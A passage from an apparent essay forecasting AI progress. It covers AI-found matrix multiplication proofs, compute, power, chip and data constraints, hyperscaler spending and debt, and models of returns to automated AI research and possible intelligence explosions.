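| 2012 | 2.3729 | 0.0008 |
| 2014 | 2.3728639 | 0.00004 |
| 2021 | 2.3728596 | 0.000004 |
| 2023 | 2.371866 | 0.0010 |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | 0.0003 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.0002 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.00016 |
| 6 October 2026 | 2.371159 | 0.00002 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.121 |

No improvement appears between 1990 and 2010, which counts as a stall. The gains from 1990 to 6 October 2026 total 0.0043.

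Every record from 1986 until then used Strassen's *laser method*. It starts from a different calculation that takes unusually little computation, repeats it many times, and sets selected inputs to zero so that many separate matrix products remain. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) describes how Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd improved the method. Their simplest analysis gave an exponent of 2.388, and analysing two copies of their starting calculation together gave 2.376. Later researchers analysed increasingly large combinations, but the gains shrank.

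AI helped little while it was applied to the same method. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) used new optimisation techniques and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs. It raised the number of adjustable values in the calculation from about 25,000 to 7 million but lowered the exponent by only 0.00016. Zadeh's paper, dated 6 October 2026, lowered it by another 0.00002. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement 28 times as large as all the earlier gains since 1990 combined.

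OpenAI's model had started from a different place, the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with three coefficients each takes nine multiplications by the school method. But one can also evaluate both polynomials at five points, multiply the five pairs of values and reconstruct the product from the results. The new proof uses savings of this kind to multiply matrices. It did not spell out an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon gave explicit algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, and other outside researchers found their own proofs of the result.

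On 22 October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proved that the ingredients of the new method could not give an exponent below 9/4. Like the limit that the laser method had been approaching, this one applied to a single method, and another method might have beaten it. Most researchers expected the true exponent to be lower, and *Partial and weighted matrix multiplication* (2024) reports the general conjecture that it is 2.

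On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better than 9/4. It shows that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at least half of *n*^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, that is about 3 million. The proof, as Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, and other reports describe it, works by contradiction:

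1. Take many separate lists and ask, for each, whether any item appears twice. A network of simple components can answer by sorting the list and comparing neighbours.
2. Suppose that somebody could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. The identities behind that method would make it possible to compress many of these networks into one much smaller network.
3. The compressed network would be too small for the task, so no such method can exist.

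OpenAI checked the argument in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The Lean version covers methods that do not use division, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was less surprised by the value 2.25 than by a proof of any limit above 2.

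Two other researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, then noticed that the proof contained another important result, which OpenAI had not announced. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that it concerns the number of logic gates needed to find a repeated item in a list. The model proved that this number grows faster than the length of the list. For comparable problems, researchers had proved only that the number grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Williams called the question "almost a black hole for research from the early 1970s".

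The exponent could fall by 0.75, from 3 to 2.25. People had achieved 83% of that by 1990 and added 0.6% over the next 36 years, and OpenAI's model supplied the remaining 16%. Someone who concluded in 2010 that the laser method was almost exhausted would have been right, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the exponent itself could hardly fall further. The experts who expected it to reach 2 were also wrong. Nobody could tell from the slow gains which of these views was right. A new method later showed that the exponent could fall further, and a proof showed that it cannot fall below 9/4.

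More money, talent or computing power cannot lower this exponent any further, but they can still go into other goals, such as finding algorithms that are faster in practice. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that nobody has yet found a realistic case in which the new algorithm is faster.

### Why mathematics gave way so quickly

A machine can check a formal proof without understanding it, no matter who wrote it. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with 17 million lines of Lean code, and that the organisations behind Lean and its main library of proved theorems declared full confidence in the proof a day later. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), Aaronson now presumes that any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless told otherwise,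 because the companies' proofs come with Lean certificates.

The October release shows why certificates are useful. Only 42% of its results came with a complete certificate. OpenAI later withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant. This is easy when the statement is short. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's paper on the zeros of the zeta function is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of its result is nine lines.

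At the end of November, volunteers used the website Left to Solve to run AI agents on tens of thousands of open problems, and within days the site listed 2,616 as solved. The Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that some of the proofs were valid but answered incorrect Lean translations of the original questions. Many of the others settled minor questions about sequences of whole numbers.

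Attempts are also cheap in mathematics. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones and about one attempt in eleven produces a result, each result costs between $1,000 and $11,000. Willison (2026) raised the question of failures in August, when OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of ten problems that had seen no progress for a decade but did not say how many others it had tried. Even if it had tried hundreds, the failures would have used only computing time.

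Finally, developers can use successful proofs to train models. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and a proof checker provides one for any number of attempts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in remarks quoted by thezvi that the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He counts improving AI among those things.

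Easy checking was not enough until models could occasionally produce a correct proof. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was just as easy to check in July 2025, when the best model failed on 95% of it, and OpenAI had tried open problems for more than a year without much success. Once models could produce correct proofs, many inexpensive attempts and automatic checking turned occasional success into hundreds of results.

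Progress has been slower in parts of mathematics that are hard to check. A program that checks proofs cannot check whether a conjecture was worth posing. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published an open letter warning that AI companies were closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes how mathematicians used to replace the problems they solved with new ones, because years of struggling with one conjecture gave them a sense of which others were worth posing.

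### The hardest remaining tasks

Solving hundreds of old mathematics problems has not yet changed much outside mathematics. A few days after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expected some uses to follow once mathematicians had understood the ideas.

In their 2023 essay in The Gradient on why AI might not transform the economy, Ramani and Wang explain how something like this could happen across the whole economy. The idea comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that the sectors with the slowest productivity growth can hold back the rest. Suppose that one unit of output takes an hour of writing and an hour of building, and that neither can replace the other. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, the unit takes 1.01 hours instead of 2, so output almost doubles. If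 AI makes writing a million times faster, output still does not quite double, so further gains have to come almost entirely from faster building.

The same reasoning applies to research. Ramani and Wang imagine a laboratory where people summarise papers and then move fluids between test tubes. If AI takes over the summaries, people still have to handle the test tubes before they can write the next paper. Automating most of the steps can therefore speed up research much less than automating all of them.

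This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish which tasks will stay hard, and some of Ramani and Wang's examples are out of date. They quoted a claim that people had "comprehensively failed" to build AI drivers, but Waymo now sells hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. They also cited an estimate that another tenfold increase in computing would take hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware, which its source called impractical, but technology companies now spend that much every year. The argument is also about the economy, so AI itself could keep improving.

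AI had mixed results in physics in late 2026, according to Defector. One OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens in a failed attempt to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even a successful theory would have needed experiments to show that it describes our universe, because several consistent theories may be possible. Defector expects AI to advance fastest in fields that rely on deduction, such as mathematics and theoretical computer science, and more slowly in fields that depend more on observation.

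Biology is further along that scale. In November OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Laboratories had to make and test the proteins to find out which worked. The news site UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, put the success rate at about 11%. That rate would be poor for a calculation but is useful in biology, where most ideas fail. Noahpinion points out that "Biology is not math" but warns that experts in other fields have repeatedly underestimated how soon AI would match them.

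A protein that binds to its target is still far from being a medicine. It has to be tested in patients, and better software doesn't shorten a trial that follows them for two years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a drug takes three years and testing and approval take seven. If AI makes the search 100 times faster, the drug arrives after just over seven years instead of ten.

But the number of new medicines also depends on how many drugs fail in trials. If one drug in ten passes its trials and better predictions raise that to one in five, companies get twice as many medicines from the same number of trials. AI could therefore speed up medicine considerably without making any single trial faster, if it becomes good at predicting what happens in the human body. Developers learn whether those predictions were right only when the trials end, so they get far less feedback to train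 AI on than in mathematics.

Robots that handle objects have a similar difficulty. Ramani and Wang noted that progress in fine motor control had lagged far behind progress in language. A robot arm that tries to pick something up once a minute makes 1,440 attempts in 24 hours. Developers can buy more arms, which costs money, or use simulations, which do not reproduce friction and soft materials exactly. Driverless cars had the same problem with rare accidents.

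## 2024 to 2026: how long money, chips, power and data can keep growing

The effort argument works only while effort keeps growing. In the Jones model, once effort stops growing, progress slows year after year, even if nobody cuts spending. The forecast for AI therefore depends on how much more money, electricity, chips and text developers can get.

In its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each constraint on growth would allow.

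| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last row covers the time signals take to travel between chips. A model processes text in steps that must happen in order, and a larger model needs more of them. Extra chips can process more text at once, but beyond a certain point this no longer speeds up training.

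Epoch AI concluded that the 2030 run was probably possible, and expected power to run short first and chips second. Its estimates have wide ranges, and at the low end a power shortage would limit the largest run to a tenth of the size implied by the trend. Epoch AI also left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### How fast compute has to grow

Each numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before it. To continue that pattern, compute would have to grow tenfold each year if models came out every two years, or about 4.6-fold if they came out every three. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You called tenfold annual growth unrealistic but thought the three-year schedule might be feasible.

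The table compares these rates with actual growth. The figure for notable models comes from Stanford HAI, and the other measured rates come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and Epoch's summary of its key findings.

| Measure | Growth per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a 100-fold larger model every two years | 10 times | 2 years |
| Needed for one every three years | 4.6 times | 3 years |
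| Compute of the largest language-model runs since 2020 | 5 times | 2.9 years |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 3.3 years |
| Compute of notable models since 2022 | 3.3 times | 3.9 years |
| Largest single data centre since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 3.9 years |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold since 2024 | 2.5 times | 5 years |

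None of these comes close to tenfold growth. OpenAI could not have trained a model 100 times larger than GPT-4 on schedule in 2025. By You's estimate, the run would have occupied 800,000 H100s, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, for months. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year and also needed them for customers and experiments.

The gap between the growth of the laboratories and that of the chip industry matters more for the future, because laboratories can expand faster than the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started with 25% and grew 3.5-fold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise by 40% a year and reach 100% in a little over four years. Their growth would therefore have to fall to that of the whole industry before 2030, and the industry's growth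 has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and sees weak signs of a further slowdown since 2024.

### Power, chips and text

Epoch AI worked out the electricity for the 2030 run from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024:

1. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they drew 27 megawatts.
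2. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times as many operations.
3. Chips should be about four times as efficient by then, and less precise arithmetic should halve the power again. A run lasting three times as long would spread the work out, so the power falls by a factor of 24 in all.
4. 5,000 ÷ 24 is about 200, and 200 times 27 megawatts is between 5 and 6 gigawatts (GW).

In a later paper, Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW of power. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's summary, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 GW.

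Supply has grown quickly too. In 2024 Epoch AI's central projection was that the United States could have about 30 GW of AI data centres by 2030. According to Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai*, a Portuguese-language article on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, AI data centres worldwide already have 29.6 GW, as much as New York State uses at peak times. If half of that is in the United States, as Epoch AI's projections assume, the country has about half the projected capacity with four years left. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI and Stanford may count capacity differently.

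Local opposition could slow the construction of AI data centres more than engineering problems do. Constantin reports that American voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

According to Epoch AI's list of large data centres, Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Assuming the chips average a third of that speed, Hyperion could complete about 2 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, a tenth of the 2030 run. In 300 days it could do almost a third. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, and at that pace the remaining tenfold increase would take two more years. The 2030 run is therefore still possible, but only if companies keep building at the recent rate for the rest of the decade.

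Chip production is in a similar position. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that a developer might have 100 million H100 equivalents for one training run in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted just over 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in early 2028, but no single company would own them all. If the largest developer could use a fifth of the total, it would have 100 million near the end of 2029.

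Memory is a weak point because only three companies supply most of the DRAM that AI systems need. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that shortages have given these companies unprecedented power over prices. When memory costs more, the same budget buys less compute.

Text is harder to assess because its quality varies so much. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up the high-quality text available to them before 2026. In 2024 they revised their forecast, predicting that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The 2024 scaling study, which Villalobos also worked on, estimated that the indexed web held 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by only 50% by 2030.

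Under DeepMind's Chinchilla recipe, the amount of training text grows with the square root of compute. The 2030 run would use about 340,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla, so it would need about 580 times as many tokens, or roughly 800 trillion. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 600 trillion words, close to the total on the indexed web, where much of the text is poor or repetitive. Images, audio and video might triple the supply, by Epoch AI's estimate, and AI models can write more text.

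So the AI100 panel had good reason to warn about data, but a shortage of text has not yet stopped pretraining from improving, as OpenAI's falling loss in 2026 shows. Reinforcement learning also depends much less on the web, because it uses the model's own attempts.

### Who is paying

Money has grown faster than most people expected. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* charts the capital spending of the *hyperscalers*, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. It rose from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026, about 70% a year. Using a different set of companies, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up their latest plans for 2026:

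| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | up to $88 billion |
| Total | up to $828 billion |

Until this year the established companies paid for most of this out of their own income. In June Epoch AI found that the cash Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle earned from their operations was growing 23% a year, while their capital spending was growing 70%. It calculated that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, and it did. According to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year and earned $542.9 billion, the first time since 2011 that their spending exceeded the cash from their operations. They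 also cut share buybacks by 83%, so they can save little more there.

The companies have promised to spend much more. 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg count, puts the same five companies' future commitments at more than $3 trillion, made up of about $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet's exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Some of this money is not for AI, and Meta will pay some of its leases over as long as 30 years. The total is therefore a poor guide to next year's spending, but it shows that the companies cannot easily change course.

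Borrowing now covers part of the gap. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, Reuters) reports that hyperscalers are on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one place more likely to spread. It put the hyperscalers' exposure through debt and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Some private lenders have already become more selective.

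In a "circular" deal, a company funds purchases of its own products. A cloud provider might invest in an AI laboratory, which then spends the money on the provider's computers. According to *Ookla*, a post on the blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud providers have on their books. If either could not pay, the providers would lose a customer they had built data centres for.

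### When spending would outgrow the economy

No industry can outgrow the economy for ever, because it would eventually need more than everyone produces. If the AI industry's spending grows 70% a year from $828 billion in 2026, and world output grows 5% a year in dollars from about $120 trillion, spending would exceed world output in 2037.

| Year | Capital spending on this trend | Share of world output |
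|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.8 trillion | 0.7% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 1.8% |
| 2030 | $6.9 trillion | 5% |
| 2032 | $20 trillion | 12% |
| 2034 | $58 trillion | 33% |
| 2036 | $167 trillion | 85% |

In 2037 the companies would have to spend more than the world produces. The real limit comes earlier, because on this trend AI would need all of the world's investment during 2034. That investment is roughly a quarter of world output and includes houses, roads and factories. Even if AI doubled the growth of world output to 10% a year, that would delay the 2037 date by only about a year.

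Growth therefore has to slow by the early 2030s at the latest, and financial analysts expect it to slow much sooner. The forecasts in Vanguard's chart show spending reaching $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Such forecasts have a poor record. Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) reports that analysts raised their estimate of 2026 spending from $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July.

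If spending leveled off, compute would still grow, because chips keep improving. The computing power of the AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year while capital spending has grown 1.7-fold, so each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before. Part of that gain probably comes from companies putting a larger share of their budgets into AI chips, so 1.5 may be too high. At 1.5-fold growth, a 100-fold increase in compute would take more than eleven years, compared with five at 2.5-fold growth.

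### What a compute slowdown would do to progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how slower compute growth would affect the length of the tasks that models can do, as measured by METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency improves as in the Jones model, with a company's experiment compute taking the place of researchers.

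From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at steady exponential rates. Given these trends, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. Compute contributes both by training AI models and by running the experiments that improve the algorithms.

The team tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at different sizes. Doubling the training compute increased the length of the tasks the models could complete by about 37%, and a single slope fitted both families fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of compute. The gains tapered off for the largest models, but less so after the team corrected for models trained on too little text for their size.

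The next table combines that slope (an exponent of 0.454) with the paper's figure for returns to research at OpenAI, about 0.95. The time horizon then grows 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89, times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale.

| Growth of compute | Time horizon doubles every | Tasks become 100 times longer in |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 times a year | 7 months | 4 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 10 months | 6 years |
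| 1.5 times a year | 23 months | 13 years |

The top row reproduces METR's long-run trend. The bottom row shows the model's prediction if spending levels off. Progress would slow severely but not stall, because task length would still double about every two years, the pace of Moore's law for chips.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's internal spending projections, which had leaked to The Information. On those projections, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Earlier milestones are delayed much less, because models reach them before the slowdown begins. If the tapering in the largest models is real, the delays are longer, with week-long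 tasks delayed by seven years instead of two.

These delays depend on the assumption that experiments are limited by compute, not by people or ideas. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this rules out a runaway in which AI systems improve their own software without more chips. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. The assumption of a steady relationship between compute and the time horizon looks weaker since reasoning models arrived. METR's time horizon began growing faster in late 2024, although nothing suggests that the leading laboratories' compute growth sped up to match. A new method can make up for some lost growth in compute, but the model cannot predict when one will appear.

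### Will revenue arrive in time?

In November 2026 the AI100 panel, twelve experts led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way." The panel found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, but that the benefits did not show up in economic statistics or company returns. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital had gone further in a 2025 post, quoted by Landymore, which said that "nothing short of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would justify the planned investments. On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of investors' doubts about AI spending.

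Optimists point to sales. The combined cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon rose 38% in a year to $126 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the present build-out with the early years of the company's cloud business, when Amazon also invested long before demand caught up, as The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports. The technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that AI spending was affordable because the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year. AI spending has since passed that figure, but it remains below 1% of world output, so it is still possible to pay for.

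Company profits are not yet a good guide to whether this spending can last, because companies count the cost of a data centre against profit gradually, as *depreciation*. Heavy spending therefore reduces cash immediately but profits only later. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta recorded $44.5 billion of depreciation in the second quarter, or about $180 billion a year. If the industry's spending levelled off at $1.2 trillion a year and the equipment lasted six years, yearly depreciation would eventually reach $1.2 trillion too. Cloud revenue would pass that level in early 2029 if it kept growing 38% a year, but it would also have to cover electricity and staff, and much of it doesn't come from AI.

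The outlook for cash is more hopeful if spending growth slows. At the rates Epoch AI measured, the five large companies' operations would bring in about $1.1 trillion in 2028 and $1.3 trillion in 2029, roughly enough to pay for the spending analysts forecast without new borrowing. The companies can probably afford to keep spending at a very high level, but they cannot keep raising it by 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still concluded in 2025 that growth would probably continue to 2030, but listed a change of mood among investors as one of the most credible reasons it might not.

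A crash would threaten AI progress more than a levelling-off, because lenders might refuse to fund even the current level of spending. Laboratories lost staff and projects after the funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s, but a crash in 2027 would leave behind data centres with tens of millions of AI chips, and whoever bought them cheaply could keep training models. Most of those chips would be obsolete within several years, so their owners would eventually have to buy new ones.

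## 2025 to 2026: whether AI research is getting harder and whether AI can do it

If spending on chips levels off, progress will depend more on how much developers gain from each unit of effort. It will also depend on whether AI systems can do research, since a company could then add researchers without hiring anyone. In both cases, the rate of progress depends on the returns to research, or *r*, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the effort behind it.

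### Estimating r for AI

For AI, the technology is usually *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If better methods let developers train an equally able model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Researchers then estimate *r* in three steps:

1. They work out how many times efficiency grows in a year and take the natural logarithm. On this scale a ninefold rise counts as exactly twice a threefold one.
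2. They do the same for research effort.
3. They divide the first number by the second.

In the Jones model, this shortcut gives the right answer as long as efficiency grows at a steady pace. Cunningham and colleagues think this was true in the past but expect it to stop being true if AI starts to speed up its own development.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the idea to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gathered measurements of how long efficiency takes to double in different fields. Training an image recogniser to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a doubling every 16 months. For translation, the doubling time was 4 to 6 months. For language models it was about 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14, but that estimate left out everything developers do after pretraining. The cost of running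 a model of fixed ability had halved every 3.6 months, though cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explained part of that. Eth and Davidson chose a middle value of about 6 months, or a fourfold gain each year.

They compared this pace with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that AI software was probably improving faster than the effort behind it was growing, so *r* was probably above 1. Close to half of the kinds of computer algorithm they considered had hardly improved on large datasets in several decades, so software does not always improve quickly.

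Newer figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough check. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700. The natural logarithm of 700 is 6.55, or about 0.94 a year over seven years. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, which is 0.7 to 1.1 in logarithms. Dividing 0.94 by these gives an *r* between 0.85 and 1.35. In their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes *r* exactly 1.

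By this measure, AI research is getting harder much faster than chip research did. With *r* near 1, keeping the pace steady takes about twice as many researchers for every doubling of efficiency, whereas each doubling of chip density took only about 15% more. Progress in AI stayed steady because companies kept multiplying their staff, and they can't do that for long. A company with 5,000 employees that grew 2.5-fold a year would employ a million people in less than six years.

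### Why the estimate could be wrong

Researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency is growing. The table shows the value of *r* implied by each of five of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, both if effort doubles every year and if it triples.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort doubles | r if effort triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining of small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
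| 2.5 times (pretraining at the largest scale) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The choice of estimate decides whether *r* is above or below 1, which is the question that matters most once AI does research.

Counting only staff also understates the effort. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Total effort therefore grows at an average of the growth rates of staff and compute, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose that salaries are a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logarithms), while compute for experiments is two-thirds and grows 3.3-fold (1.19). Effort then grows by 1.10 a year in logarithms, and *r*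 falls from about 1.02 to 0.85. The companies' AI agents are a third kind of effort. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how large that share has become.

A subtler problem is that some improvements work only at large scale, which is why the first two rows of the table differ. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which ability equals the smaller of *A* (the quality of the algorithms) and *T* (training compute), multiplied by *T*. If both are 10, ability is 100. If researchers then raise *A* to 1,000 while compute stays at 10, ability is still 100, because there is too little compute for the better algorithms to help. Under the usual formula, *A* times *T*, ability would rise a hundredfold.

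If AI worked like this, better methods would stop helping soon after compute stopped growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers had good reason to look for methods that suit large scale because companies expected ever more compute. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for different methods, which they haven't had to do so far.

### What r means once AI does the research

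A high *r* does not make a technology improve itself. The chip industry's *r* was about 5, far above anything in AI, but chips did not automate chip research. If AI systems could do all of AI research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more of these systems, which would find still better algorithms. Eth and Davidson call this a *software intelligence explosion* if progress keeps accelerating without additional hardware.

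The outcome depends on whether *r* is above or below 1. Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and the researchers never duplicate each other's work. Suppose also that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| r | The tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 256 years | about 510 years |
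| 0.8 | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1.9 | about 10 days | 21 months |

If *r* is 1, the added researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of the problems. If it is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last until something else runs short. If it is below 1, progress slows unless people add chips or other effort from outside. Most people would call the slowdown at an *r* of 0.5 a stall.

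*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is an appeal to policymakers whose 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. It cites central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The authors calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. By the table's simpler arithmetic, a tenfold rise takes 19 months with an *r* of 1.9 but about four years with an *r* of 1.2. The forecast is therefore sensitive to *r*, which nobody has measured well.

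Using a single *r* also assumes that many weak researchers are equal to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks. The slower of the two sets the overall pace, so an explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

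Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. When the model runs many times with inputs drawn from their ranges, an explosion occurs in 49% of the runs. It occurs in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% mostly shows how much the result depends on the disputed growth rate of efficiency. It isn't a forecast, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

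### How strong the loop is now

AI does not yet do all of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much it has to help before progress feeds itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their calculation goes round the loop:

1. Historically, one extra point on the index has taken about 15% more compute or 15% more algorithmic efficiency.
2. With an *r* of 1, raising efficiency by 15% takes 15% more research effort.
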